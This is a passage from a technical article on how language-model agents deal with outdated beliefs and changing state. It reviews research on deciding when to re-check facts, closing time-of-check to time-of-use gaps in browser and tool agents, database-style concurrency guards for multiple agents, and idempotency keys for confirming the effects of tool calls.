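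When a mistake costs more than 162, the agent does best to abstain without checking the volume. Between 162 and 172, a "free" reading would change its decision, but the benefit is smaller than the cost of the check. Above 172, the check is worthless because no result would change the decision. Even after a "free" reading, there is a 0.6 per cent chance that the volume is taken, which is too high for the agent to delete it.

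The upper threshold depends heavily on how accurate the check is. If the agent runs a second check whose errors are independent of the first's, and deletes the volume only when both read "free", the threshold rises from 162 to about 2,900. If the check is perfect and costs less than 0.9, there is no upper threshold.

The range is much narrower in the earlier three-state example, where a status check can't detect that someone used a volume overnight and then released it. The expected loss with a check is $0.145 + 0.05\,\theta$, so the agent should check only if the loss from a mistake, $\theta$, is between 2.9 and about 17.

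The age of the reading moves both thresholds. This table returns to the simpler model, in which the check is 95 per cent reliable:

| Age of last reading | Chance the volume is taken | Check if a mistake costs more than | Abstain if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 25 | 4,100 |
| 1 day | 10% | 2 | 162 |
| 3 days | 27% | 1.3 | 48 |
| 7 days | 52% | 1.1 | 17 |

If the penalty for a mistake is 20, the agent should delete the volume when its last observation is an hour old, check again when it is one or three days old, and abstain when it is a week old. A rule such as "re-read anything older than a day" doesn't account for the penalty, so it will sometimes lead to pointless checks and sometimes allow reckless actions. Wang and colleagues give the example of a 60-day-old shipping address, which an agent can use unchecked to send routine printed documents but should confirm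 before shipping something valuable.

The thresholds also depend on the penalty for abstaining. If the agent can abstain by asking a colleague, at a penalty of 0.1 instead of 1, it should check only when the penalty for a mistake is between 0.7 and 7, and ask the colleague when it is higher.

### AMV-Guard

Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into AMV-Guard, a program that reviews each state-changing action before the agent carries it out. A language model and a set of rules first list the action's preconditions. A statistical model then estimates the chance that each underlying memory is wrong, using features such as its age, source, recorded confidence and conflicts with other memories. The program calculates the value of each possible check, runs the most valuable one, updates its probabilities and repeats. When no check is worth running, it lets the action through or abstains. If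 a precondition is almost certainly false, it sends the evidence back to the agent, which can propose a different action.

Evaluating checks one at a time can miss cases where two checks are useful together. Suppose a deletion has two independent preconditions, each with a 0.1 chance of being false, and deleting when either is false incurs a loss of 20. Even if a perfect check confirms one precondition, deleting still has an expected loss of 2, compared with 1 for abstaining, so the agent would abstain anyway. Neither check is worth running alone, but running the second if the first passes reduces the expected loss from 1 to about 0.29. AMV-Guard therefore looks two checks ahead when no single check has any value. In development tests, this raised the share of safe actions it allowed from 17 to 100 per cent, and it allowed no harmful actions with or without the extra step.

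The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated phone with contacts, messages and settings. The agent built up memories in one session. The researchers then either changed some of the phone's state without telling the agent or changed nothing, and let the agent work from memory until it proposed an action that would change something. Some cases had unreliable checks or none at all. The table gives results with the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The first and third columns leave out cases where the agent had proposed the wrong action to begin with.

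| Method | Harmful actions let through | Average cost of checks | Cases acted on | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 66.7% | 0 | 100% | 68.2% |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| Checks chosen in advance | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% | 73.9% |

AMV-Guard acted in 44 per cent of cases. These included every case where the originally proposed action was safe, a third of the total, so the low rate wasn't due to excessive caution. In the rest, the agent proposed a new action after seeing the evidence. In another 32 per cent of cases, the agent finished without needing an approved action, and in the remaining 24 per cent AMV-Guard abstained.

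The method that checked everything still let through many harmful actions because it had no rule for abstaining when the evidence remained weak. Like AMV-Guard, the method that chose its checks in advance let no harmful actions through. Both used the same probabilities and had the same option to abstain, so the safety comes from those two features. Choosing each check based on the last result mainly saved money, cutting costs by 34 per cent.

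Across all cases, including those where the agent had proposed the wrong action, 7 per cent of runs with AMV-Guard still caused harm. Checking that a message's recipient has the right number doesn't help if the user never asked for a message. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, AMV-Guard again let no harmful action through in the cases it could judge, but the agent completed 70 per cent of its tasks, compared with 77 per cent when it never checked.

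In a separate test, Wang and colleagues kept the action and memories fixed and changed only the severity of a mistake. AMV-Guard ran checks in 0, 16 and 63 per cent of cases at low, medium and high severity. At high severity it let through no harmful actions, but at medium severity it let them through in 64 per cent of cases, the same rate as a version that ignored severity. Anyone who sets the severity too low will get the same lack of protection.

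AMV-Guard also did worse under conditions it wasn't trained on. When the tools, subject area or style of language were unfamiliar, it failed to list 4 to 8 per cent of the critical preconditions, so it couldn't check them, and it let through harmful actions in 8 to 15 per cent of cases.

In the second environment, a simulated set of everyday apps called AppWorld, the researchers used only the part of AMV-Guard that decides whether to check. It gave each action one combined precondition and one combined check. Across 200 runs of 100 tasks, harmful actions fell from 19 per cent without checks to 8 per cent. But AMV-Guard also stopped about 30 per cent of safe actions, and the agent completed 28 per cent of its tasks, compared with 35.5 per cent without checks. The method that chose its checks in advance had a similar rate of harmful actions (8.4 per cent) and completed slightly more tasks (30.5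 per cent), though its checks used more resources. With so few tasks, the small differences between those two methods could be due to chance.

### EnvProbe and the cost of a step

Many agents have a limit on how many steps they can take, so each check uses up a step that could have gone towards the task. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, tested a method called EnvProbe under such a limit. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, kept a table of beliefs. Before each action, EnvProbe gave every belief a score that was the sum of four signals, each between 0 and 1:

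- how important the belief is to the task;
- how closely the next action depends on it;
- how long ago the agent last checked it, reaching the maximum after ten steps;
- how unsure the agent says it is.

If the highest belief score passed a threshold and the agent had checks left, the agent used a step to read that belief's true value, then planned again.

In a simulated world of tools that depend on one another, the agent decided when to check again using importance, dependence and its own uncertainty. At the end of a run, 43.1 per cent of its beliefs were correct, compared with 31.3 per cent when it checked at regular intervals. Leaving out importance lowered the figure to 27.1 per cent, and leaving out dependence lowered it to 31.0 per cent. Leaving out the agent's uncertainty raised it to 48.8 per cent.

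That last version had more accurate beliefs but completed only 8.2 per cent of its tasks, compared with 20.5 per cent for the full method. Song and Cai attribute the drop to checks taking steps away from the task. The step limit can have this effect, since if a run lasts 20 steps and the task needs 12 actions, a ninth check makes success impossible. But removing a signal from the sum can only lower the scores, so with the same threshold the agent should check less often. Counting the checks each version ran would help settle whether they caused the drop.

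In this environment, none of EnvProbe's checks was recorded as correcting a wrong belief, which makes it harder to say why beliefs about tools improved. Song and Cai attribute this to limitations in the scoring, because some of the fields had no value yet. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from filling in blanks instead of correcting stale beliefs.

The abstract says that EnvProbe substantially improves the accuracy of beliefs compared with not checking, across three environments. The paper's own tables contradict this for the two spatial environments, where the agent keeps track of routes, doors and objects:

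| Method in the spatial environments | Beliefs correct at the end |
|---|---|
| No checks | 38.7% |
| EnvProbe | 33.9% or 34.1% |
| Checks at regular intervals | 30.3% or 30.7% |

Where there are two figures, the paper gives different values in different comparisons. The comparisons may not cover the same runs, because the paper also gives both 35.2 and 30.3 per cent for a method that checks whatever the agent is least sure of. On these figures, EnvProbe scored higher than regular checks but lower than no checks at all. A method that was given the information about which beliefs were wrong also scored lower than no checks, at 36.4 per cent, apparently in the same environments.

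A check in these environments always returns the true value, so it can't directly make a belief worse. But it reveals only one fact, and it replaces an action that might have shown the agent several other things, such as a move through a building that reveals what is in the next room. This could explain the result.

### How often to reconsider a plan

Researchers measured a similar trade-off long before language models. *Introducing the Tileworld* describes a simulated robot in a changing environment. Experimenters could adjust both to see which ways of deliberating worked best. The robot scores points by filling holes that appear and disappear, so if it deliberates too long, the hole it was heading for may be gone.

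*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents that differed in how often they reconsidered their plans. A bold agent finishes its current plan before thinking again, while a cautious one reconsiders at every opportunity. When the world changed slowly and thinking took time, bold agents did better because cautious ones spent time rechecking plans that were still good. As the world changed faster, bold agents spent more time on plans that no longer made sense, and caution became worthwhile.

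The same pattern follows from Howard's rule. An ideal agent reconsiders exactly when doing so would change its plan, which happens more often in a fast-changing world. Mistakes do less harm in Tileworld than in a storage account, though, because a robot that reaches a vanished hole has lost only time. A mistaken deletion can do enough harm to justify checking first, even if the state hardly ever changes.

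### Stated confidence as a trigger

A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is in each belief and check those with low confidence. This can't catch a false belief that the model holds confidently. If an agent has ten false beliefs and is confident about six of them, checking only the uncertain ones will find at most four. Song and Cai prove the general version of this limit. Stale beliefs are particularly likely to be missed, since the agent had good evidence when it formed them and its log contains no reason to doubt them.

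Wang and colleagues tested AMV-Guard using raw confidence, taking the higher of the confidence recorded with the memory and the confidence the model stated. AMV-Guard ran no checks and let harmful actions through in 66 per cent of cases, about the same rate as never checking. When it used probabilities that the researchers had adjusted using past cases, it let no harmful actions through.

Recalibration replaces each stated confidence with the success rate observed at that level of confidence. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) used it with the small open model Qwen3-8B on questions about obscure facts. It cut the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model answered only 23 per cent of the questions correctly without looking anything up, so the initial gap suggests that its stated confidence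 was usually fairly high.

A small gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't guarantee that an agent can use confidence to decide when to check again. A program that reported 23 per cent confidence for every question would have almost no gap, but the agent couldn't use that figure to choose which answers to look up. The adjusted confidence figures need to differ between true and false beliefs. When Ding and colleagues gave the adjusted figures to the model, its average score, which counted correct answers and penalised lookups, rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

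Qwen3-8B used probabilities well when they were accurate. In a puzzle with three boxes, one of which held a prize, it could open a box at once or accept a penalty to check first whether the prize was inside. When the prompt gave each box's probability of holding the prize, the model followed the study's reference strategy in 94 per cent of 100 rounds. When the prompt omitted the probabilities, it did so in 23 per cent, but no player could have chosen well without them. The model also needed to reason in writing. With reasoning switched off, it followed the strategy in only 20 per cent of rounds, even though it had the probabilities.

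In a more realistic task, the model had to read a data file in an unknown format. It could test one feature of the format at a time or run its code straight away. Both the untrained model and one trained by reinforcement learning always ran a test first, whatever the relative penalties for testing and running code. When given estimates of the likely format based on the file's name, the model began to vary its approach with the penalties. The trained model's score rose from 0.259 to 0.268, so always testing first had lowered its score only slightly here. An agent that always checks first will do well where checks use few resources and mistakes are serious, as with the volume.

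An accurate self-assessment also has to affect what the agent does. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) examined three small open models from the Qwen and Llama families. At each decision point, it copied the conversation and asked the model, in the copy, how useful the latest result was. The models rarely acted on these judgements by stopping their search. But when instructed to finish and answer, they did so at 89 to 98 per cent of decision points. A developer could therefore use ordinary code to stop or continue the search based on the model's assessment.

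Code can also check the log for evidence without relying on the model's stated confidence. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tests whether the information available to an agent before each state-changing action supported that action. A refund, for example, may require evidence that this particular charge is a duplicate, is eligible for a refund and has the right amount. The amount of another charge doesn't count, even if it is the same. For the volume, this rule would reject a deletion based on a different volume's status, or on a label the agent had guessed from the name. It would still accept yesterday's reading unless the developer also set an age limit, which should depend on how quickly the fact changes and how much harm a mistake would do.

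## Changes between the check and the action

Suppose the agent checks the volume again this morning and finds it free and still labelled "test". The model takes ten seconds to process the result, and the delete command takes a moment longer to reach AWS. If a colleague relabels the volume "production" in that time, the agent still deletes it. Security researchers call this delay the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap, and were studying it in operating systems by the 1990s. Checking again shortens the gap but can't close it, because the agent always reads before it acts. The gap closes only if the system that carries out the action makes the check as part of the action.

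### A click that lands on something else

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, follow the gap through one step of a browser agent, using an example from the Forbes home page:

1. The page finishes its first load, and the agent captures it.
2. The model decides where to click. One step of reasoning typically takes 5 to 15 seconds.
3. Meanwhile, an advertisement loads and partly covers the spot.
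4. The agent clicks where it had planned to, and the click opens the advertisement.

The command is the same as the one the model chose, but it now refers to something else. Let $s_c$ be the state when the agent checks, $s_u$ the state when it acts, and $\text{Bind}(a,s)$ the button or value that action $a$ refers to in state $s$. The action goes astray when

$$\text{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \text{Bind}(a, s_u).$$

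A person would see the advertisement appear and wait, but the agent doesn't observe the page while the model is generating the next action. Browsers give outside programs no general way to freeze a page during that time.

Desktop and phone agents have similar gaps. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao et al., 2026) cites an average gap of 6.5 seconds on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and gaps of 4 to 15 seconds on Android.

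How much this matters depends on how fast the environment changes. Under the constant-rate formula used earlier for ageing beliefs, a page that changes every 30 seconds on average has a 28 per cent chance of changing during a ten-second gap. For a fact with the volume's 0.1 chance per day, the chance over the same gap is about 1 in 82,000. An hour's wait for a manager's approval raises it to the 0.4 per cent given earlier. A constant rate probably understates the risk for web pages, because many of their changes come in the first few seconds after loading, when the agent looks.

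### Ten browser agents

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. Between the agent's check and its action, an element moved, a pop-up appeared, a price or stock level changed, or a one-time code expired. For example, an agent told to buy a ticket for at most $600 saw a price of $500, but the price rose to $700 before the agent pressed the button.

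The ten agents failed in 125 of the 140 combinations of agent and case. All ten failed every case with a changed value or an expired code. The 15 successes came from three agents that succeeded in every case where elements moved. These agents select an element in the page's code instead of a position on the screen, so their clicks follow a button that has moved and usually fail if it has gone.

These results are good evidence that the agents had no protection, but they don't show how often agents meet such changes in ordinary use. The built pages changed on a fixed schedule, and Jiang and colleagues picked the real sites because the content on them changes.

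Their defence records relevant changes to the page while the model generates its next action, and checks the record immediately before the agent acts. If the page has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They added it to a sample agent from OpenAI and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The defence prevented failures in all 14 cases, each of which went wrong without it. Telling the agent in its prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, because the agent still acted on an old view of the page. The defence cut the gap between check and action from around ten seconds to 0.13 seconds and added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

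This test counts a cancelled action as a success, even though the user may not get what they asked for. For example, an agent that needs ten seconds to enter a code that expires in five will never log in, with or without the defence. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that harmless updates, such as a refreshed advertisement, can cause needless stops.

NightWatch, a system by Su and colleagues, is designed to pick out the changes that matter. While a large model reasons, a smaller one monitors the screen and checks fixed conditions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the target is still visible. Ordinary code then determines whether to interrupt the reasoning or cancel the pending action. On 49 tasks with changing web pages, this raised the success rate of an agent using a large model from 39.5 to 44.2 per cent, a gain of about two tasks. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh,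 Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a vision model also checks the precondition of each state-changing step, and a blocked step can go to another agent or a person. Both methods still check before acting, so a short gap remains between the check and the action.

### Gaps between tool calls

Agents that use tools instead of a screen have the same problem whenever they read something in one call and rely on it in another. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built TOCTOU-Bench, a benchmark for this problem, from 66 simulated tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. They reviewed the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand and found 56 tasks in which a later call relied on an earlier reading that something else could have made false. These tasks leave room for harm, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often a change actually happens between the two calls.

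They tried three defences with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage checking and acting in separate steps reduced the number of risky plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools caught 14 per cent of the risky sequences the agent planned, because it judged each pair from the tools' descriptions without seeing the task. Merging two tools into one worked better. In the messaging environment, it cut the average time between the two operations from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to read the first result before making the second call.

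With all three in place, the share of runs containing a gap fell from 12 to 8 per cent, or from about eight runs to five. The 12 per cent is far below 56 out of 66 (85 per cent), probably because the gaps were counted by the monitor, which misses most of them.

A merged tool works for checks that ordinary code can make, such as whether the volume's label is still "test". It can't make judgements that need the model, such as whether a post in the team's channel means somebody now depends on the volume.

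### Locks, version numbers and conditions

Database engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, and they have several ways to keep a reading and a write consistent.

One way to prevent changes between the check and the action is for the agent to lock the volume's record before reading it. Nobody else can then change the record until the agent has finished. This is safe for everything the lock covers, but colleagues have to wait while the model runs. If two agents each hold a lock that the other needs, neither can continue. This is called a deadlock.

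Optimistic concurrency control lets everyone work without waiting for each other and checks for conflicts at the end. In a common form, each record has a version number that increases with every change. An agent that read the volume's record at version 17 sends a command to delete the volume only if its record is still at version 17. Web servers can accept a similar condition in the If-Match request header.

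The write can also contain the preconditions themselves. In SQL, the standard database language, the deletion might be

```sql
UPDATE volumes SET deleted = true
WHERE id = 'v' AND attached = false AND label = 'test';
```

The database checks the conditions and makes the change in a single operation. If a condition on the volume's record is false, nothing changes, and the database reports that it updated no rows. AWS works similarly when it refuses to delete an attached volume.

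A version check and a condition check can give different results for the same change. Suppose each attachment or detachment raises the version, and a colleague attached the volume, wrote to it and detached it after the agent read the record. The record is now at version 19, so a version check blocks the deletion. The SQL above allows it because the volume is unattached again and its label is the same. But if the colleague only corrected a typo in the volume's description, the version check blocks a deletion that is still safe.

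A version check also depends on every relevant change raising the version number. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents across cloud servers and devices, reports a browser experiment with a revision check. The check rejected an action when a newer observation had replaced the one it was based on. But when the page changed without a new observation, the old revision still counted as the latest, and the action went ahead.

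### The ShiftGuard experiments

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how well these guards separate harmful changes from harmless ones. In one of their examples, an agent wants to promote a data snapshot, making it the official copy. It has read that the snapshot passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet, that policy allows the promotion and that its record is at version 17. Just before the agent's write, another program makes one of three changes:

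| Change before the write | Global guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails, version becomes 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit field changes, version becomes 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A note goes into a separate table, version stays 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

The global guard blocks the write if anything in the system has changed, and the version guard blocks it if the snapshot's own record has changed. The condition guard rechecks the facts that make promotion safe. Only the failed validation makes promotion unsafe, so the condition guard gives the correct result in all three cases.

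Zheng and colleagues' test system, ShiftGuard, covers sixteen operations of this kind, including restarting jobs, deleting files and granting access. They ran the operations on the PostgreSQL database, using scripted commands instead of a live model. They tested each guard on 3,520 decisions, 1,600 of which involved a harmless change.

| Guard | Unsafe writes, of all decisions | Harmless changes blocked | Safe results, of all decisions |
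|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

These rates come from forced races, in which the other program always made its change at the worst moment, so they don't estimate how often agents run into such changes in practice. Unguarded writes went wrong in all five of the dangerous kinds of case, out of eleven kinds tested, which gives the 45.5 per cent. The experimenters' choice of cases determined both this figure and how many harmless changes raised a version number.

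In the forced races, the change always came between the check and the write, so a separate check immediately before the write was no better than not checking. Zheng and colleagues then let the timing vary. Up to sixteen programs each made 20 changes a second while agents paused for up to 0.3 seconds before writing. At worst, 66 per cent of unguarded writes were unsafe, compared with at most 0.2 per cent when the agent's software checked immediately beforehand. A last-moment check therefore removes nearly all the risk when nobody controls the timing. Making the condition part of the write removes the remaining risk for the facts the condition covers. It was also faster in the forced races, with a median of 0.19 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 for the separate check.

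Like any incomplete list of preconditions, the condition guard misses hazards that the list doesn't cover. Zheng and colleagues tried five such hazards, such as deleting a file that another job had just started to use, or granting access after the approval had expired. All five got past the guard in every trial. The version guard stopped the three that changed the target's own record, but not the two that changed another table.

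Adding the missing condition isn't always enough. For the file deletion, the added condition was that no other job refers to the file. This worked if the other job had already saved its reference, but not if it was still saving when the deletion began, because the database could check the condition against data from just before the save. The deletion was safe in all 100 of these overlapping trials only when both programs had to lock the file's record first. Permissions in a separate service cause a similar problem. When the agent's software checked authorisation there before writing, 9.1 per cent of writes in the forced races were unsafe because someone had revoked the permission between the check and the write. The same could happen with a manager's approval in an email system.

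Version guards can also fail if they rely on the model to copy the version number. Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 commands that three small open models had written. The guard let through unsafe writes in 4.9 per cent of decisions when it used the model's number, and in none when it used the number that the surrounding software had recorded at the time of the reading. Nearly all the failures came from Phi-4-mini, which miscopied the number in 44 per cent of its commands. If the model reads version 17 but writes 18, and a dangerous change then raises the record to 18, the numbers match and the write goes ahead. The other two models copied the number almost perfectly, but a developer can avoid the problem altogether by having code supply it.

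After the guard blocks a write, the agent has to decide whether to try again. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models various notices about a write that was no longer safe. When the notice said only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models tried again 48 per cent of the time. Replacing the copy with the current state cut this to 27 per cent. When the notice also said that a precondition had failed, the rate was 5 per cent, and naming the condition reduced it to 1.6 per cent. The guard would have blocked the repeat attempts too, but more informative notices meant fewer wasted attempts.

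### Edits that carry their own check

An agent can build a guard into a command even when the system has no version numbers. Suppose a text file lists volumes to delete and, below them, volumes to keep. The heading "Keep" is on line 12, and the agent wants to protect a volume by adding it under that heading. It sends the command "insert after line 12", but a colleague has just added a volume to the deletion list, which moved the heading to line 13. The agent's volume is added to the end of the deletion list, and the editor reports success.

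If the agent instead asks the editor to find the text "Keep" and insert the volume after it, the edit lands in the right place wherever the heading is. If somebody has renamed the heading, the editor finds no match and changes nothing, and the agent can read the file again. The quoted text works as a condition inside the write, much like the second line of the SQL command.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested 640 edits to 224 Python files that changed slightly between the agent's reading and the edit, for example through an added line or changed indentation. After a shift of one line, edits that used line numbers damaged 99.1 per cent of files without an error message. Edits that had to match the surrounding text exactly were never applied in the wrong place.

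Exact matching is safer but leads to many refusals, and it succeeded in only 18 per cent of the trials with a changed file. Accepting an approximate match raised the success rate to 98 per cent, but it misplaced 2 per cent of edits, and 39 per cent of those that changed several places at once. Quoted text can also appear more than once in a file. When the editor took the first exact match, about 2 per cent of edits were wrong, so it should refuse if there is any doubt. Althoubi's own tool requires a minimum amount of quoted text and a single match, and it misplaced one edit in 8,320 trials.

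An edit like this checks only the text it quotes. If the agent adds a call to a function whose behavior someone has changed in another file, the edit succeeds but the program may break.

### Several agents at once

When several agents share a set of files, any of them can change a file that another has already read. Many systems avoid this by giving each agent its own copy and merging the copies at the end, but by then the agents may have made incompatible choices. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, a system in which the agents work in one shared copy. STORM records the version of every file an agent reads and accepts a write only if all of those files are unchanged, so it would catch a changed function in a file the agent had only read. When it rejects a write, it returns the target file's current text, any changes to that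 file and a list of the other files that are out of date. It also briefly reserves the file for the agent so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

Liu and colleagues tested STORM on a benchmark in which agents fill in missing code in 16 Python libraries. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, STORM's agents passed an average of 82.5 per cent of the tests per library, compared with 63.8 per cent for agents with separate copies and 66.4 per cent for a single agent. STORM also beat separate copies with two other models, but its average per library was slightly lower than a single agent's. The gain with Claude may not all come from rejected writes, because STORM's agents also leave comments for one another about what their code is meant to do.

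Checking the target of a write doesn't catch every conflict. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes two agents working on the same cluster, a group of machines that runs a company's services. A faulty release has put the wrong software on some services, and agent A lists the services and starts repairing them. Agent B is preparing a "canary", a trial copy of one of those services, and copies the faulty software before A repairs the original. The canary wasn't on A's list, so it keeps the faulty software, and both agents report success.

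Checking the original service again wouldn't have stopped agent B, because its software hadn't changed when B made the copy. The result is wrong because the agents couldn't have produced it by working one after the other. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired software. If B had gone first, A would have found the canary and repaired it. Database theorists call a set of interleaved operations serialisable if its result matches some such order, and both full locking and full optimistic control guarantee this. Lyu and colleagues ran the canary case with each method:

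| Method | Time | Software on the canary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Repaired |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Faulty |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Repaired |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | Repaired |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Repaired |

With locks, the agents deadlocked and B had to start again. With optimistic control, B finished, failed the final check and discarded 32 seconds of work. CoAgent notified B that the service's software had changed. B worked out that only the canary's software depended on it, fixed that with one command and kept everything else.

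CoAgent puts the agents in a fixed order at the start, and notices about changes go only from earlier agents to later ones. Without an order, corrections could go on forever. If one agent must set $x$ to half of $y$ and another must set $y$ to half of $x$, every correction by one makes the other's result outdated.

Lyu and colleagues built ten pairs of tasks that were bound to conflict and ran each pair ten times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without coordination, 13 per cent of runs ended correctly. Compared with running the agents in turn, CoAgent's share of correct runs was within about 5 percentage points, and it was 1.4 times as fast and used 15 per cent more tokens. In five of the 100 runs, the agent received the notice but misjudged whether it mattered. Such a mistake may be acceptable when the agent is changing a setting that it can correct later, but not when it is deleting a volume. CoAgent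 therefore delays any action that it can't reverse until every earlier agent has finished.

In these tests, optimistic control used 83 per cent more tokens than running the agents in turn. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) reports much less overhead for snapshot isolation, a related method that checks at the end whether anyone has changed what the agent read. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4o sessions, out of 100 per cell, in which an agent finished an operation based on an outdated reading.

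| Guard | Editing and review | Planning and execution | Sorting support tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Locks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Snapshot isolation | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Khan warns that the design of the tasks largely determined these rates. In the editing task, for example, both agents always read the document before either wrote to it. The zeros for that task also overstate the guards' success, because both guards discarded the reviewer's change in every session. The remaining 3 per cent came from an agent that read a ticket and passed on its decision without writing anything. Snapshot isolation checks only operations that write, so it did not catch the outdated read.

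Snapshot isolation increased token use by about 8 per cent on one task and did not clearly increase it on the others. Locks increased the cost of sorting tickets by 62 per cent with GPT-4o and 124 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results probably differ from those of Lyu and colleagues because the conflicts destroyed different amounts of work. Khan's guards discard a single operation, whereas optimistic control in the CoAgent tests restarted the whole agent.

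Khan also reproduced a lost update, in which one write silently erases another, in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. The example came from an open report in the project's issue tracker, so races like these do occur in released software, but a single report is not enough to estimate how often.

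## Confirming what an action did

A guard can ensure that an action's preconditions hold when the action commits, but the agent still has to find out what the action did. The plan that detached the volume, took a snapshot and deleted the volume worked because its snapshot command returned only when the copy was complete. If the command had returned as soon as copying started, the plan could have deleted the volume before a backup existed.

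### Replies and effects

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, separate what a tool call does to the state from the reply the agent gets. They call a tool atomic if its reply always matches the change it made. Many real tools aren't atomic, and their replies can mislead an agent in several ways:

| Problem | What the agent sees | What happened |
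|---|---|---|
| Silent failure | "Success" | There is no snapshot |
| Partial success | "Success" | The agent ordered snapshots of five volumes, and three exist |
| Timeout after the write | An error | The snapshot exists |
| Delayed visibility | "Success", then a listing without the snapshot | The snapshot exists |

An agent that believes the reply in the first two cases will delete data that has no backup. In the last two, it may repeat an action that has already worked. Delayed visibility is common in services that keep several copies of their data. A write reaches one copy first, so an agent that reads another copy a moment later gets the old state.

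### A payment that times out

Suppose an agent pays a supplier's bill of $400:

1. The agent sends the payment request.
2. The bank takes $400 from the account.
3. The connection drops before the bank's reply arrives, and the agent gets a timeout error.
4. The agent sends the request again.
5. The bank takes another $400.

The agent would have got the same error if the first request had never reached the bank, and in that case a retry would have been right. An idempotency key, a label that the agent's software attaches to the request, lets the agent retry without knowing whether the first request went through. The bank stores the key with the result, and if a second request arrives with the same key, it returns the stored result and moves no money.

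| Policy | If the request was lost | If only the reply was lost |
|---|---|---|
| Never retry | Unpaid | Paid once |
| Retry without a key | Paid once | Paid twice |
| Retry with the same key | Paid once | Paid once |

The key has to stay the same for a retry and differ for a new payment. Mansoor and colleagues compute it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and the current time slot. If the slots are an hour long, a payment that times out at 09:59 and a retry at 10:00 get different keys, so the bank pays twice if the first payment went through. Two identical $400 payments that the user wants at 09:10 and 09:40 get the same key, so the bank ignores the second. Software can avoid both errors by creating a random key when the agent decides to pay and storing it until the payment is settled.

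Some actions don't need an idempotency key because repeating them changes nothing. Deleting the same volume twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but taking a snapshot twice makes two snapshots. Setting the volume's label to "test" twice is harmless only if nobody else changes the label in between. If a colleague relabels the volume "production" after the first attempt, the retry erases the correction.

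### True, false or unknown

Some services don't accept keys, and a key doesn't tell the agent whether the action worked if the retry times out too. Mansoor and colleagues therefore wrap each tool in code that, after an unclear reply, waits briefly and then runs a read-only check for the effect. If the check returns "true", the code reports success. If "false", it repeats the action with the same key, and if "unknown", it waits and may check again.

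The third value is necessary because an effect can exist before it is visible. Suppose half of all payments that time out went through, and 20 per cent of those are still missing from the account's listing five seconds later. If the agent looks then and finds no payment, the chance that it went through anyway is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5} \approx 0.17.$$

A check that could return only "true" or "false" would return "false" here, and retrying without a key would pay twice about one time in six. If only 2 per cent of payments are still missing after a minute, waiting a minute before checking cuts that risk to about 2 per cent.

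Mansoor and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. The other was to record an invoice. The simulation injected faults at three levels. At the highest level, the chance of a timeout after the write was 35 per cent and the chance of delayed visibility was 25 per cent. The table gives percentages of 25 runs, first for an agent that retried without checking and then for one with the added code. A duplicate is an effect that happened more than once when it should have happened once.

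| Task | Faults | Runs that succeeded | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92 → 100 | 20 → 0 |
| Customer | Medium | 84 → 100 | 44 → 16 |
| Customer | High | 64 → 100 | 72 → 20 |
| Invoice | Low | 100 → 100 | 32 → 0 |
| Invoice | Medium | 96 → 96 | 52 → 16 |
| Invoice | High | 96 → 100 | 76 → 20 |

The first agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out the keys, so its scores don't show how often an agent would make these mistakes without those instructions. Duplicates clearly fell, although only four of the six reductions are statistically significant. The success rates are less informative because, with the added code, every customer run at the highest fault level counted as a success, even though a fifth of them contained duplicates and the task required exactly one message.

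Oddly, some duplicates remained even though the code also used keys. A gap in the paper's procedure could explain some of them. With one retry allowed, as in the experiment, the procedure repeats the action and then reports "failure" without checking the result. It also reports "failure" if the check still returns "unknown" at the end. A model that receives this report may order the action again, possibly with a different key.

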